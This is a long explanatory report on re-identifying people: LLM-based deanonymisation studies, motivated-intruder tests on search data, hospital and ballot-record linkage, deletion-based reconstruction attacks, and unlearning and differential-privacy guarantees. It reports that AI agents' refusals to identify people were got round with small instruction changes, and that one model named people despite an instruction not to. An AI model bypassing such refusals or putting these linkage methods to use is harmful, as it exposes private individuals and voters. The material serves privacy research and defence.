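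Matching texts by content seems to behave more like face recognition than like matching by style. When the model uses the tail complexity it gives face recognition, its curve stays within three percentage points of the measured result at every pool size in the Hacker News test. That curve gives about 35 per cent for 260 million people, roughly the adult population of the United States, while the straight line gives about 24 per cent.

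Neither figure is reliable. A pool of 260 million is about 3,000 times larger than the largest one tested, and the model's typical error is more than 20 percentage points even when extrapolating 1,000-fold. The model's estimates also include every guess, whereas the Hacker News results include only the confident ones. The evidence suggests that some people would remain identifiable in a whole country, but it is too weak to show whether the share would be closer to one in ten or one in two.

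### When the right person may not be there

The results above assume that the right person is always among the candidates. If Mina has never written anything online, she won't be among them, just as an unregistered resident won't be in a voter file.

Suppose an attack names the right person for 50 per cent of the people in the pool, the wrong person for 5 per cent of them, and someone for 5 per cent of the people outside it. If everyone is in the pool, 50 of every 55 names are right, a precision of 91 per cent. If only one person in ten is in the pool, 1,000 attempts produce 50 right names, 5 wrong names for people in the pool and 45 wrong names for people outside it, so precision falls to 50 per cent.

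Lermen and colleagues report that when only one person in 10,000 is in the pool, their attack still identifies at least 9 per cent of those who are, at 90 per cent precision. Their test was too small to show this. Among a million people, 100 would be in the pool and the attack would correctly identify nine of them, so 90 per cent precision would allow only one false match among everyone else. The researchers tested the attack on 5,000 people who weren't in the pool. Even if it matched none of them, the true rate of false matches could easily be hundreds of times higher than one in a million.

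### Later tests on interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, with identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues tested their agents on the interviews of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. They checked the results by hand and judged that the agents had named nine scientists correctly and two wrongly.

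In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) ran a larger test on all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4 per cent) that passed several rounds of checking. Even these matches are uncertain, because nobody outside the company knows who the participants were.

To get reliable answers, they also had a language model write 822 fake interviews about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to pages about themselves. The five best model set-ups named 47 to 48 per cent of these people. Three models whose parameters anyone can download named 15 to 28 per cent using only what they had learned in training. A language model can therefore supply the auxiliary data as well as do the matching.

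The models' stated confidence also predicted fairly well which of their answers were correct. For the six strongest set-ups, keeping only the answers that the model marked as high or very high confidence raised precision from 18–45 per cent to 89–97 per cent.

The gap between 3.4 and 48 per cent probably has more to do with the people than with the models. Everyone in the fake interviews had a public web page that the models could find, and the details in the interviews came from those pages. Many of the real participants may have no such page, or may have said little that appears on it.

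### A test on Google searches

The largest test with verified answers used search records. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. Under rules the European Commission set in July 2026, Alphabet must remove account details and the time of day, give only a broad region for each search, and drop searches that contain a name or other specific term unless more than 50 signed-in users have searched for it. The data links at most three related searches by the same person.

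d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, tried to identify people in this data. In a motivated intruder test, competent people without inside knowledge try to break the anonymisation. A team of six worked for three weeks on searches made between March and August 2026 in Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Spain.

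The researchers chose 98,501 targets, mostly people whose names appeared in the public programmes of conferences and other events. Someone at a conference in another region might look up their employer's website or the library hours in their home town, and those searches would stand out among local ones. The researchers used language models to build a profile of each target from public sources, and Google's Gemini model to look for searches that matched the profile.

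| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Targeted | 98,501 |
| Claimed matches | 1,972 |
| Confirmed | 93 |
| Wrong | 1,118 |
| Unclear | 761 |

The attack found 0.094 per cent of its targets. Precision was 5.7 per cent, excluding claims that Alphabet couldn't check. When a team member reviewed each match before submitting it, precision rose to 11.3 per cent, but the attack found a smaller share of the targets. Each confirmed match took about three hours of work, or €105 at average EU labour costs, not counting Alphabet's checking time or the cost of running Gemini.

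Alphabet checked each claimed match by comparing the name with the one on the Google account used for the search. It could not check searches by people who weren't signed in, and someone other than the account holder may have made the search. It reported only totals for batches of at least ten, so the team never learned which matches were right. A real attacker would not know either.

Alphabet also funded the study but had no say in its design. When Alphabet tested an earlier draft of the rules, it reported identifying several people in under two hours, so the low rate does not obviously reflect bias in the sponsor's favour.

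d'Entremont and colleagues call the risk insignificant because 0.094 per cent is below a limit of 0.47 per cent that they had calculated in advance. The limit depends on assumptions about how well contracts and audits would deter attackers. If every unclear match were correct, the rate would be 0.87 per cent, above the limit.

They warn against applying the result to other people, for whom it could overstate or understate the risk. The targets had unusually detailed public profiles, so most people may be harder to find. But an ethics board barred the team from targeting anyone they knew, and the team didn't use social media pages that require a login. Personal knowledge can matter a lot. Intruders in an earlier test on the 2021 census of England and Wales made 81 claims, of which 59 were about family and friends and 40 were correct.

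The low rate is also weak evidence about attacks that start with a record with no name, as an attack on Mina's note would. The team tried 24 such attacks and found two possible matches, too few to send to Alphabet.

The difference from the Hacker News test comes mostly from how much each record contains. A Hacker News account may hold years of comments, while these records held up to three searches with the rare terms removed. Someone who recovers one line of a nurse's note is in a position closer to the search team's, unless the line mentions something very unusual.

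### What AI companies can do

AI companies can train their models to refuse requests to identify people, and can monitor how customers use them. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a blog post about the study, Lermen argues that both safeguards have limits. Summarising a profile, computing embeddings and ranking candidates all look like normal work when a customer requests them separately. Some agents refused to help during the research, but small changes to the instructions got round the refusals.

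Wen and Li tested the effect of telling the model, in the service's own instructions, not to identify anyone. On 143 of the fake interviews, average accuracy fell from 75 to 22 per cent. Two set-ups never gave the right name, while Llama 4 Maverick named someone in 139 of the 143 interviews.

Withholding the name didn't always protect the person. In 37 per cent of the cases where a model declined to name anyone, the right name had appeared in its search results. In 58 per cent of those cases, the answer still described the person's job, employer or other distinguishing details. Someone who could see the search results, or who searched for that description, might still find the name.

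Editing the text first helped less than the instructions did. Automatically masking names, places and similar terms reduced average accuracy only to 62 per cent, because ordinary descriptions of people's work still identified them. Replacing identifying details with false ones reduced it to 34 per cent, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

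None of the companies' safeguards apply to an attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately. Two of the five best set-ups in the interview test used models anyone can download, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, and an attacker running one can leave out the privacy instruction.

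## How often the whole chain names the right person

To link Mina Calloway's name to her deleted row, an attacker must exactly reconstruct every field used for matching. Mina must also be in the public file, her details there must still be correct, and nobody else in the file can share them.

### Multiplying four rates

Suppose an attacker rebuilds 70 per cent of a clinic's deleted rows exactly on birth date, sex and ZIP code. The voter file lists 72 per cent of these patients, and 90 per cent of their entries are still correct. For 60 per cent of patients, nobody else in the file has the same three details. If the rates are independent, the share of patients the attacker names correctly is:

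0.7 × 0.72 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27

None of the four rates is very low, yet the attacker names only about 27 people in 100.

The attacker also names some people wrongly. In about 55 cases out of 100, the patient's own entry doesn't fit the rebuilt row, because the row is wrong, the patient isn't listed or the entry is out of date. The attacker then names a stranger if exactly one stranger's entry fits. If there is a 60 per cent chance that no stranger in the file fits a given row, and people are spread evenly, there is about a 31 per cent chance that exactly one does. The attacker therefore names the wrong person in about 17 of the 100 cases.

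The table shows what happens if the attacker halves the failures at one step, for example by raising exact reconstruction from 70 to 85 per cent.

| Change | Right names per 100 people | Wrong names per 100 people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.7 | 62% |
| Exact reconstruction, 70% to 85% | 33.0 | 13.8 | 71% |
| Listed in the file, 72% to 86% | 32.5 | 14.0 | 70% |
| Entry still correct, 90% to 95% | 28.7 | 16.0 | 64% |
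| Alone on the three details, 60% to 80% | 36.3 | 9.8 | 79% |

How often people are unique on the matching fields has the largest effect here on both the number of correct names and precision, and it varies far more in practice than how many people the file lists. In the Texas file that Ansolabehere and Hersh studied, only 0.42 per cent of voters had a unique combination of birth year, sex and ZIP code. If the attacker had only those three fields and everything else stayed the same, the share of people named correctly would fall from 27 in 100 to about two in 1,000.

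### When the rates depend on each other

Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the exact rate for the whole chain only if each step's rate describes the people who passed all the earlier steps. Researchers have measured the steps on different people, such as Florida defendants for reconstruction and Texas voters for uniqueness, so nobody knows how the failures overlap.

The share of people the attacker names correctly could depend heavily on how much the failures at each step overlap. In the example, the four steps fail for 30, 28, 10 and 40 per cent of people. These rates add up to 108 per cent, so with little overlap the attacker could fail to name anyone correctly. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the attacker would correctly name 60 people in 100.

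More moderate dependence still changes the result. Suppose the attacker rebuilds 90 per cent of the rows of people whose details are unique, and 40 per cent of everyone else's. The average is still 70 per cent, but the attacker names 35 people in 100. If the rates are instead 55 per cent and about 93 per cent, the attacker names 21.

The records of people who are easier to single out may be reconstructed more or less accurately than others. A model may retain more about unusual people, who are also easier to single out by age and race. For exact birth dates the connection is probably weak, since having an uncommon birthday in a ZIP code doesn't make someone's medical record unusual. In the 2010 Census, by contrast, swapping made the reconstructed rows less accurate in small blocks, where people were easiest to single out.

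### High scores and missing fields

*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* used cosine similarity as its score, which can be near-perfect when a birth date is wrong as easily as when an age is wrong. Suppose a table stores Mina's birth date as the numbers 1979, 3 and 14, and the attack returns 1984, 9 and 2. The cosine similarity is 0.99998, because the year is so much larger than the month and day. An attacker who searched the voter file for someone born on 2 September 1984 would not find her.

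Rescaling the fields so that they vary by similar amounts makes the score more informative, but the score still combines all the fields into one number. With ten rescaled fields, a row with nine correct values and an age off by four or five years can score about 0.996.

A bigger obstacle is that the model may never have used the fields in a voter file. The public files of the American Community Survey, which supplied the regression attack's income data, give age in whole years and don't identify areas with fewer than 100,000 people, so a model trained on them can't reveal a birth date or a ZIP code.

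Ding, Hardt and colleagues defined the usual version of this income task when they rebuilt UCI Adult. It has ten fields: age, sex, race, marital status, schooling, occupation, type of employer, weekly working hours, birthplace and relationship to the householder. Voter files commonly include only the first three. Harlow County has about 625 adults of any given age and sex, and if 5 per cent of them are Asian, about 31 people would match a row like Mina's on those three fields, even if the row were reconstructed perfectly.

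The text-matching methods might still link an occupation and birthplace to a name through an online professional profile. A voter file would not help much.

A clinic's model would probably also lack exact birth dates. Age predicts a hospital stay about as well as the exact date does, so a developer has little reason to keep the day and month. Models trained on text are different, because a nurse's note may include the patient's name, and anyone who recovers that line can identify the patient without a public file.

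### Where the published attacks stop

*Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, covers two kinds of privacy attack on unlearning, membership inference and reconstruction, neither of which produces a name. The regression attack, TRACE and the attacks by Gao and colleagues stop at the rebuilt record. None of these studies followed a deleted record through a model to a name in a public file, although someone else may have.

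The census linkage by Abowd and colleagues came closest to testing the whole chain. They reconstructed rows, attached names and checked the results, but they started from published tables instead of a model. The figure of 27 in 100 is therefore calculated from assumed rates. The available evidence on the last step, naming the person, comes from attempts to identify people in real records, which did not need reconstructing.

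### Tests in which someone checked the names

*Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* collects several tests that compared suspected matches with the truth.

| Records and what the testers matched them to | Suspected matches | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital records under Safe Harbor, to marketing data | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| UK Labour Force Survey, to information on the web | 50 | 6 (12%) |
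| UK Labour Force Survey, to commercial data | 50 | 14 (28%) |
| UK Living Costs and Food Survey | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| The same survey with more precise geography | 42 | 18 (43%) |
| Washington State hospital records, to news reports | 35 | 8 (23%) |

The first row shows Kwok and Lafky's 2011 test for the US health department, which correctly named two people, or 0.013 per cent of all the records. In the UK tests, better auxiliary data or more precise geography raised the share of names that were correct, and more precise geography also let the testers make twice as many claims.

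These rates are much lower than the 93 per cent precision of the voter match in the Personal Genome Project test, where the profiles included full birth dates and ZIP codes, both of which Safe Harbor removes. An attacker with a coarse reconstruction should expect rates closer to those in the table.

In another UK test, testers looked for people in 89 published tables. They were right in 61 per cent of claims about themselves or family and 36 per cent of claims about a neighbour. All but one of the claims were about people they already knew.

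Latanya Sweeney, who also ran the genome test, bought Washington State's hospital data for $50 and compared it with 81 news stories about people in hospital. In 35 cases, exactly one record fitted the story. *Saying it's Anonymous Doesn't Make It So*, by Sweeney, von Loewenfeldt and Perry, reports that a journalist contacted patients and found that the matches were all correct. That is consistent with eight confirmations if the journalist reached only eight patients. The 23 per cent would then be the share of matches that the journalist checked, and precision could be much higher.

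In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues repeated the method on hospital data from Maine and Vermont, then tried it again after reducing the data to what Safe Harbor allows.

| State | People named in news stories | Single match in the state's data | Single match after Safe Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 244 | 69 (28%) | 8 (3%) |
| Vermont | 47 | 16 (34%) | 5 (11%) |

Redaction removed most of the matches but not all, because news stories include details, such as the cause of an injury, that Safe Harbor leaves in the record. The table counts cases in which one record best fitted the story, not matches that a patient confirmed. A single match is more reliable here than in a voter file, though, because the Maine data was supposed to include every inpatient stay in the state in 2010 and so should be missing few patients who might also have fitted.

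In all these hospital tests, the researchers started with a named person and looked for the record. An attacker with Mina's rebuilt row would have to find her name from the record, without a news story about her to help.

### A blind test on environmental health data

Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues, in *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, tested whether an attacker could name participants in a study of household pollution in California. The study had collected air and dust samples from 50 homes. One team held the participants' names and addresses, and another tried to work them out from a redacted version of the data. Neither team knew what the other had until the end, although the attackers had two practice rounds with the scorers first.

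In Atchison Village, the attackers matched details such as the number of bedrooms and the year of construction to a $35 property tax register. They correctly named 8 of the 32 participants there when the data included exact birth years, and one when it gave only 10- or 20-year ranges.

With only 32 people, the first rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 42 per cent. It is still far above the 0.04 per cent of Americans whom Sweeney had estimated to be unique on birth year, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code. House details were in a public file with names, even though they don't look like personal data. The same could be true of some field in a clinic's model, so checking only for birth dates and ZIP codes could miss part of the risk.

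The law school data raises the same issue. A professor sued the State Bar of California for the exam scores, grades and race of everyone who had taken its exam between 1972 and 2007. The professor's experts proposed four ways of protecting the data, two of which relied on k-anonymity, which requires each record to look the same as at least k − 1 others. The experts applied this rule to only some of the fields, and Sweeney used the others to help put names to records.

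Sweeney reports matching names to records under all four proposals, and the courts refused to release the data. Sweeney was an expert witness in the case, and von Loewenfeldt and Perry were lawyers for one of the parties. The finding shows that people could still be singled out, with Black and Hispanic test-takers more exposed than white ones, but it doesn't show how often the names were correct.

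### Matching ballots to voter files

Some election offices publish cast vote records, which list every choice on each ballot without the voter's name. The voter file lists who voted and often where and how. *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2025) measured how many voters' choices someone could work out by combining the two for the 2020 general election in Maricopa County, Arizona.

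The two files share three details: the precinct, the method of voting and the ballot style, which is the set of contests a voter can vote in. If ten people in a precinct voted in person with the same ballot style and all chose the same candidate for president, anyone with the voter file knows how each of them voted in that contest. If one of them chose someone else, nobody outside the group can be sure how any of them voted.

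The risk therefore depends on how small and how one-sided the groups are. For a group of N voters choosing between two candidates with expected shares w₁ and w₂, the expected number of exposed voters is:

N × (w₁ᴺ + w₂ᴺ)

A lone voter is always exposed. If the candidates' expected shares are 70 and 30 per cent, a group of five has 0.85 exposed voters on average, a group of ten has 0.28, and a group of 22 has less than 0.01.

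| What the county publishes | Voters with at least one choice exposed | Voters with none exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Totals by precinct | 19 | 99.999% |
| Totals by precinct and voting method (its existing practice) | 1,088 | 99.95% |
| Individual ballots | 3,492 | 99.83% |

The county had about 2.09 million voters and around 60 contests on the ballot. Releasing individual ballots would have roughly tripled the number of exposed voters, but they would still have been a very small share of the total. Nearly half of those exposed had cast provisional ballots, which officials give to people whose eligibility they still have to check. Provisional ballots made up only 0.3 per cent of all ballots.

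Some voters could also work out more than the public could. If 20 neighbours voted by post and only one chose a different candidate, that voter would know how the other 19 voted. This would reveal the votes of another 2,798 people, each to a single neighbour.

Kuriwaki and colleagues deliberately left out other clues, such as when someone voted. In Georgia, a similar clue mattered a great deal.

### Georgia's ballot records

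Georgia's ballot scanners give each ballot record a number that is supposed to hide the order in which people voted. In October 2022, researchers showed how to recover that order from the numbers. Georgia did not install the corrected software.

In August 2026, Princeton researcher Max Springer described giving the published findings and public election records to an AI coding agent that cost $20. Springer reports in *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* that the agent recovered the order of 1.52 million ballots from the May primary, or 98.9 per cent of in-person ballots in 114 of the 139 counties it examined.

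Even when the order of the ballots is known, without further records only about 1 per cent of early in-person voters had a single possible ballot, for example because they were the only Democrat to vote in their precinct that day. With records of when people checked in, the agent matched most of the 650 early voters in Heard County to a specific ballot. Springer reports the same result for 1,860 voters at one site in Cherokee County. AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, described more than 2,200 of these matches as known "with fair certainty".

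A reader's comment on Springer's post disputes how certain the matches are. People take different amounts of time to vote, so they may scan their ballots in a different order than they checked in. If someone checks in and leaves without voting, every later match could be off by one. Gabriel Sterling of the Georgia secretary of state's office told the newspaper that a fair amount of guessing remains.

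At least one match has been checked. Alexander Glover, a law student, gave a stranger written consent to look for Glover's ballot from the May primary. The stranger correctly named every candidate Glover had chosen, according to *Officials must rebuild public confidence in electoral procedures* (Glover, 2026). Getting a whole ballot right by luck is unlikely, so the method can work. But one volunteer is too few to estimate how often it does, and a failed attempt would have been less likely to reach a newspaper.

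Officials responded mostly by restricting the records:

- **Redaction.** The secretary of state's office told counties to send it requests for certain records, which it would release with the revealing parts blacked out. Brumback (2026), in *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*, reports that it was also working with a vendor to scramble the order of the records before release.
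- **A rejected software rule.** One member of the State Election Board proposed a rule that would have required a software update. The Georgia State Election Board's *Rule 183-1-11-.01 Ballot Secrecy* (2026) called for "proper randomization" of ballot numbers. The board rejected it in August. A state lawyer had argued that the state hadn't certified the update, that installing it would take months and that the legislature hadn't provided the money.
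- **An emergency meeting.** The board met on 1 October, less than two weeks before early voting began, as Bot Mutiny's *Georgia Election Board Meets on AI Ballot Secrecy Flaw* (2026) reports. By 5 October the state had begun redacting the records, according to International Business Times' *AI Could Link Georgia Voters To Their Ballots* (2026).

Redaction can't protect voters whose records other people already have, including the ballots from May, and it doesn't stop the scanners from creating traceable records. On 13 November, an election-security campaigner and two Georgia voters asked a court to stop a non-profit that helps audit the state's elections from accepting such records. Coalition for Good Governance's *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026) argues that removing only the ballot number often leaves a record traceable. The group is a party to the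 dispute, so its account is not neutral.

Texas had a similar problem without a faulty scanner. In 2024 The Texas Tribune and Votebeat confirmed that some voters' choices could be worked out from public records, and the state issued emergency guidance on what to redact. A website had already published what it said was a former party chair's ballot. The former chair neither confirmed nor denied it, so readers could not tell whether the match was right.

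### Telling a right match from a wrong one

An attacker can sometimes be certain of a person's answer without checking it. If everyone in a group voted the same way, the attacker knows how each member voted without matching ballots to people. The same is true when a published table allows only one answer for everyone who fits. This certainty depends on both files being correct and complete.

Most matches don't come with that kind of proof, but a field the attacker didn't use for matching can help. Suppose the rebuilt rows and the voter file both include race. In this section's first arithmetic example, 62 per cent of the attacker's names were right.

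Suppose race agrees for 95 per cent of right matches and, by chance, for 40 per cent of wrong ones. A match is then about 79 per cent likely to be right if race agrees, and about 12 per cent likely if it differs.

The attacker can also use the overall rate of agreement to estimate precision without knowing any true answers. With these figures, race would agree for 74 per cent of all the names. An attacker who saw that rate, and knew the 95 and 40 per cent, could work backwards:

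(0.74 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.62

The 40 per cent is easy to estimate by pairing rows and voters at random. The 95 per cent is harder to estimate because it depends on how many errors the reconstruction makes. The calculation also doesn't identify which names are right.

Checking a sample of matches is more direct. To measure a precision of about 62 per cent to within 10 points, an attacker would need the true answers for about 90 matches. A researcher can get these answers from volunteers or from whoever holds the original records. An outsider would have to contact the people named, who may not answer truthfully and would then know about the attack.

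For a row like Mina's, the diagnosis would confirm the match, but no public file contains it. The attacker could raise the odds of naming the right person by adding fields, but could not confirm the name without asking Mina or someone who knows her.

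## Protecting deleted records

A clinic that deletes Mina Calloway's record can promise her that its model no longer depends on the record, or that nobody else can find out what the record contained. Researchers have defined both guarantees precisely, and neither protects the patients whose records remain. Most unlearning methods aim to match exact retraining, which provides only the first.

### What forgetting means

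*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) sets the strictest standard by comparing two worlds. In the real world, Mina gives the clinic her data and later asks it to delete them. In the ideal world, she never contacts the clinic. The clinic has deleted her data properly if its own files and everything it has sent to anyone else look the same, or very nearly the same, in both worlds.

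Erasing a row does not achieve this. If the clinic stores patients' files side by side on a disk, the gap left by Mina's file shows how big it was. The clinic also can't share her data while it holds them, because it can't make the recipient delete them. Garg and colleagues describe a looser version of this requirement for organisations that forward deletion requests.

Mina's own actions can also preserve information that she later deletes. Suppose a website turns her real name into a coded user name, and she then opens a second account with that code as her name. If she deletes only the first account, the second still holds the code, and the website can turn it back into her name.

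The standard is meant for organisations that want to comply. In general, the clinic can't prove to Mina that it deleted her record, since it could have kept a secret copy.

*Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) separates forgetting from privacy. It requires only that the clinic's own files hold nothing about Mina that other people don't already have. A clinic that meets this standard has forgotten her, even if people remember a total it once published that included her visits. Exact retraining meets the standard, because afterwards the clinic holds only the remaining records and what it computes from them.

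### How one person's deletion exposes another

Suppose five patients spent 2, 3, 7, 9 and 12 nights in hospital, and the clinic publishes the median, 7. The patient with 12 nights asks for deletion. The clinic recalculates from the other four records, whose middle values are 3 and 7, and publishes the lower one. It has now revealed how long another patient stayed, though that patient never asked for deletion. Averaging the two middle values would not help much. The clinic would publish 5, and the patient who left, knowing the old median was 7, could work out that the other value was 3.

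Cohen and colleagues use an example of this kind but concede that it is open to objection because an exact median reveals one patient's value even before any deletion. They therefore prove a stronger claim. For some tasks, an organisation can publish a result that protects everyone as long as the data stay fixed. But if it recomputes the result after each deletion, an attacker who controls a few records can delete them one at a time and reconstruct nearly all the others.

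The attack uses deletions to query the data. Suppose a confidential list contains half of 1,000 known people, and the attacker has added 3,000 dummy entries under each of the 1,000 names. The organisation publishes only the number of names that appear 2, 5, 8 or any other number of times that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. This figure starts at 0 because people on the list appear 3,001 times (remainder 1) and everyone else appears 3,000 times (remainder 0).

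The attacker then withdraws two of the dummy entries for Mina. If she is on the list, her name now appears 2,999 times and the figure rises to 1. If she isn't, her name appears 2,998 times and the figure stays at 0. Withdrawing a third dummy entry restores the starting position, so the attacker can ask the next question.

A little random noise in the figure would hide whether one person is on the list. But the attacker can ask about hundreds of people at once by withdrawing two dummies for each, and the figure then gives roughly how many of them are on the list. Results like Dinur and Nissim's show that enough of these answers reveal almost the whole list unless the errors are about as large as the square root of the number of people, which is about 32 here.

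That version needs three million dummy entries. Cohen and colleagues then alter the task so that the number of dummies left determines which questions the organisation answers, and each release answers a large batch of them. The number of records the attacker must control still grows with the size of the dataset, but can do so arbitrarily slowly. This requires a weaker privacy guarantee for each release than researchers normally accept. With a normal guarantee, the attacker would need more records.

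The result shows that "equivalent to retraining" can't serve as a privacy guarantee, because a system can meet that standard perfectly and still expose the data of nearly everyone who stayed in the dataset. It doesn't predict what would happen to Mina's neighbours, since no clinic would publish figures like these.

### Competing definitions

Other researchers have tried to write definitions of deletion that exact retraining does not automatically satisfy. Cohen and colleagues find that these definitions rule out some ordinary services, such as publishing an exact total or running a bulletin board where people can post and later remove messages.

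| Definition | What it protects | Does exact retraining always satisfy it? | Are exact totals and bulletin boards possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godin and Lamontagne | The organisation's own files hold nothing extra about the person | Yes | Yes |
| Garg and colleagues | Nobody can tell that the person was ever there | No | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Nobody can tell which of two records the person deleted | No | No |
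| Chourasia and Shah | No single later release reveals the deleted record | No | No |
| Cohen and colleagues | Later releases reveal nothing new about people who stay | No | Yes, but exact medians are not |

A total fails Garg and colleagues' definition because people saw a figure that included Mina's data. Gao and colleagues' definition is more permissive and lets outsiders know that a deletion has happened. But if Mina has two records, one for 17 visits and one for 3, and deletes one, the fall in the total shows which one she deleted.

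Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, considered people who choose their deletion requests after seeing what the organisation has published. Suppose Mina posts on a patients' bulletin board. Someone has her post removed, and then has Paul's removed if hers mentioned Paul, or Leon's if it didn't. Anyone who looks at the board later can learn something about Mina's deleted post by seeing whether Paul's or Leon's is missing. Chourasia and Shah prove that preventing this requires protecting the remaining records too.

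Their definition applies to each release separately, so it can miss what two releases reveal together. Suppose the clinic publishes a random four-digit number unrelated to its patients, say 4,120. When Mina leaves, it adds her 17 visits and publishes 4,137. Each number is random on its own, but subtracting the first from the second gives her 17 visits.

Cohen and colleagues' own definition covers the whole sequence of releases. If someone with only the first release and the values of the deleted records could produce all the later releases, then those releases reveal nothing new about anyone whose record remains. A total passes this test, since anyone can subtract 17 from 4,812. The exact median fails, because the first median (7) and the deleted value (12) are not enough to work out that the next median will be 3.

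The definition deliberately leaves people who delete their data exposed. Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be free to delete their data even at some risk, provided they understand it. That is a lot to assume of a clinic's patients. Mina would have to know that the clinic had published the old total, that somebody might have kept it, and that her request would produce a new total to compare it with.

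### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from a published result, whatever else they know. The organisation adds randomness to its calculation so that, for every possible output:

P(output, given Mina's record) ≤ e^ε × P(output, given any other record in its place)

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0, the output would not depend on Mina's record at all. At ε = 1, no output can be more than e (about 2.718) times as likely with her real record as with a different one.

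Suppose an attacker starts by giving one candidate record a 1 in 100 chance of being Mina's, which is odds of 1 to 99. A release at ε = 1 can raise the odds to at most 2.718 to 99, a probability of 2.7 per cent. A second release at ε = 1 that also includes her record can multiply the odds by up to 2.718 again, to 7.389 to 99, or 6.9 per cent. The values of ε add up in this way across all releases that use a record.

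| Total ε | Highest possible chance, starting from 1 in 100 | Highest possible chance, starting from 1 in 3.65 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 1 | 2.7% | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 2 | 6.9% | 1 in 490,000 |
| 4 | 36% | 1 in 67,000 |
| 8 | 97% | 1 in 1,200 |

The last column uses the number of possible combinations of birth date, sex and diagnosis in one ZIP code. At ε = 8, the guarantee gives almost no protection to a person whose record the attacker has already narrowed down to 100 candidates, but an attacker who starts with no idea which combination is right would still be very unlikely to find the right row.

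These are upper limits, and a real attack may fall well short of them. They also depend on how an organisation defines ε. Some definitions compare the data with and without Mina's record instead of swapping it for another. Under those definitions, a swap counts as one removal and one addition, so the same ε allows the attacker the square of the factor.

Balle and colleagues turned this into a bound on reconstruction. An attacker's chance of rebuilding a record to a given accuracy is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it that accurately without the model. Protection therefore depends as much on how hard the record is to guess as on ε. Even a fairly large ε protects a whole row, which is hard to guess, but a single field may be easy to guess. If 30 per cent of patients like Mina have epilepsy, the odds calculation allows an attacker at ε = 1 to become up to 54 per cent confident that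 she has it.

### Who pays for a second model

If the clinic trains its models without differential privacy, comparing the ones from before and after retraining exposes Mina. Under differential privacy, an attacker learns little more about her record from the second model, and the patients who remain face the higher risk. This is because the guarantee on the first model already holds against someone who knows every other patient's data, and a model trained only on those data can't reveal more than they do. If both models use ε = 1, the ceiling for Mina stays at 2.7 per cent. Paul's record is in both models, so his ceiling is 6.9 per cent, and it rises each time another patient leaves and the clinic retrains.

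An organisation can avoid that rise for simple statistics. In a method Cohen and colleagues describe, it adds noise to a total once, then subtracts each deleted value exactly. If the noise turns 4,812 visits into 4,850, the clinic publishes 4,833 after Mina leaves. Paul's protection doesn't weaken, however many people delete their records after her. But the two published totals differ by exactly Mina's 17 visits, so the method protects everyone except the people who ask for deletion. It is possible to protect both groups, but the error must then grow with the logarithm of the number of deletions.

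Another option is to train with a very small ε and ignore deletion requests, on the grounds that the model reveals almost nothing about anyone. But the guarantee weakens for groups. If ten relatives with similar records ask for deletion, the limit for the ten together is e^(10ε), so ε has to be small enough to cover everyone who might ever ask. The approach also doesn't help Mina if she wants the clinic to stop using her data.

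### What the protection costs

If no patient can have more than 50 visits, the standard method at ε = 1 adds noise with an average size of 50 to the total number of visits. That is about 1 per cent of a total of 4,812, but about half the total for a ward of 20 patients with 97 visits between them. The noise in the 2020 US census matters most in small places for the same reason.

Training an accurate neural network privately is harder, because the program limits how much each record can change the parameters and adds noise at every step. The guarantee is also usually slightly weaker, allowing a tiny probability that the ε limit fails. In experiments with small image models, Balle and colleagues found that differential privacy could stop reconstruction with little loss of accuracy, because reconstructing a whole image is much harder than detecting that it was in the training data.

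Differential privacy reduces the performance of large language models more. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with ε of at most 2. Google said it performed roughly as well as models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. The guarantee applied to sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than to people, so someone whose details appeared in many documents had less protection than the ε value suggests.

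A developer can't add this protection to a model that people have already downloaded. It also doesn't stop the guesses that any model of similar patients makes possible.

### Cheaper measures

Most organisations will rely on simpler steps. Each one weakens a particular part of the attack.

| Measure | What it breaks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding old model versions | Reconstruction by comparing two models | Attacks on the current model, and copies already downloaded |
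| Grouping deletions | Reconstruction from simple models and totals | Language models, and break-ins while the records wait |
| Coarsening the model's inputs | Linkage to a named file | Free text, rare conditions and guesses about small groups |
| Removing birth dates from public files | Linkage to those files | Old copies, commercial lists and other named files |

An organisation that withholds its old models from outsiders may still keep them for itself. If the model is a linear or logistic regression, anyone with the old version and the remaining patients' rows can calculate the deleted row, as Balle and colleagues' informed attacker did. The clinic could therefore rebuild Mina's record unless it destroyed the old model and its back-ups.

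The same problem affects RELOAD, a program that Newatia and colleagues designed so that organisations could erase records at once. It stores sums called gradients, which measure how the model's total error would change if each parameter moved slightly. When Mina leaves, the clinic computes the same sums for everyone else and subtracts them from the stored ones to get her contribution, which RELOAD uses to remove her record's influence from the model. Removing information about particular people from Llama 2 7B took under eight minutes.

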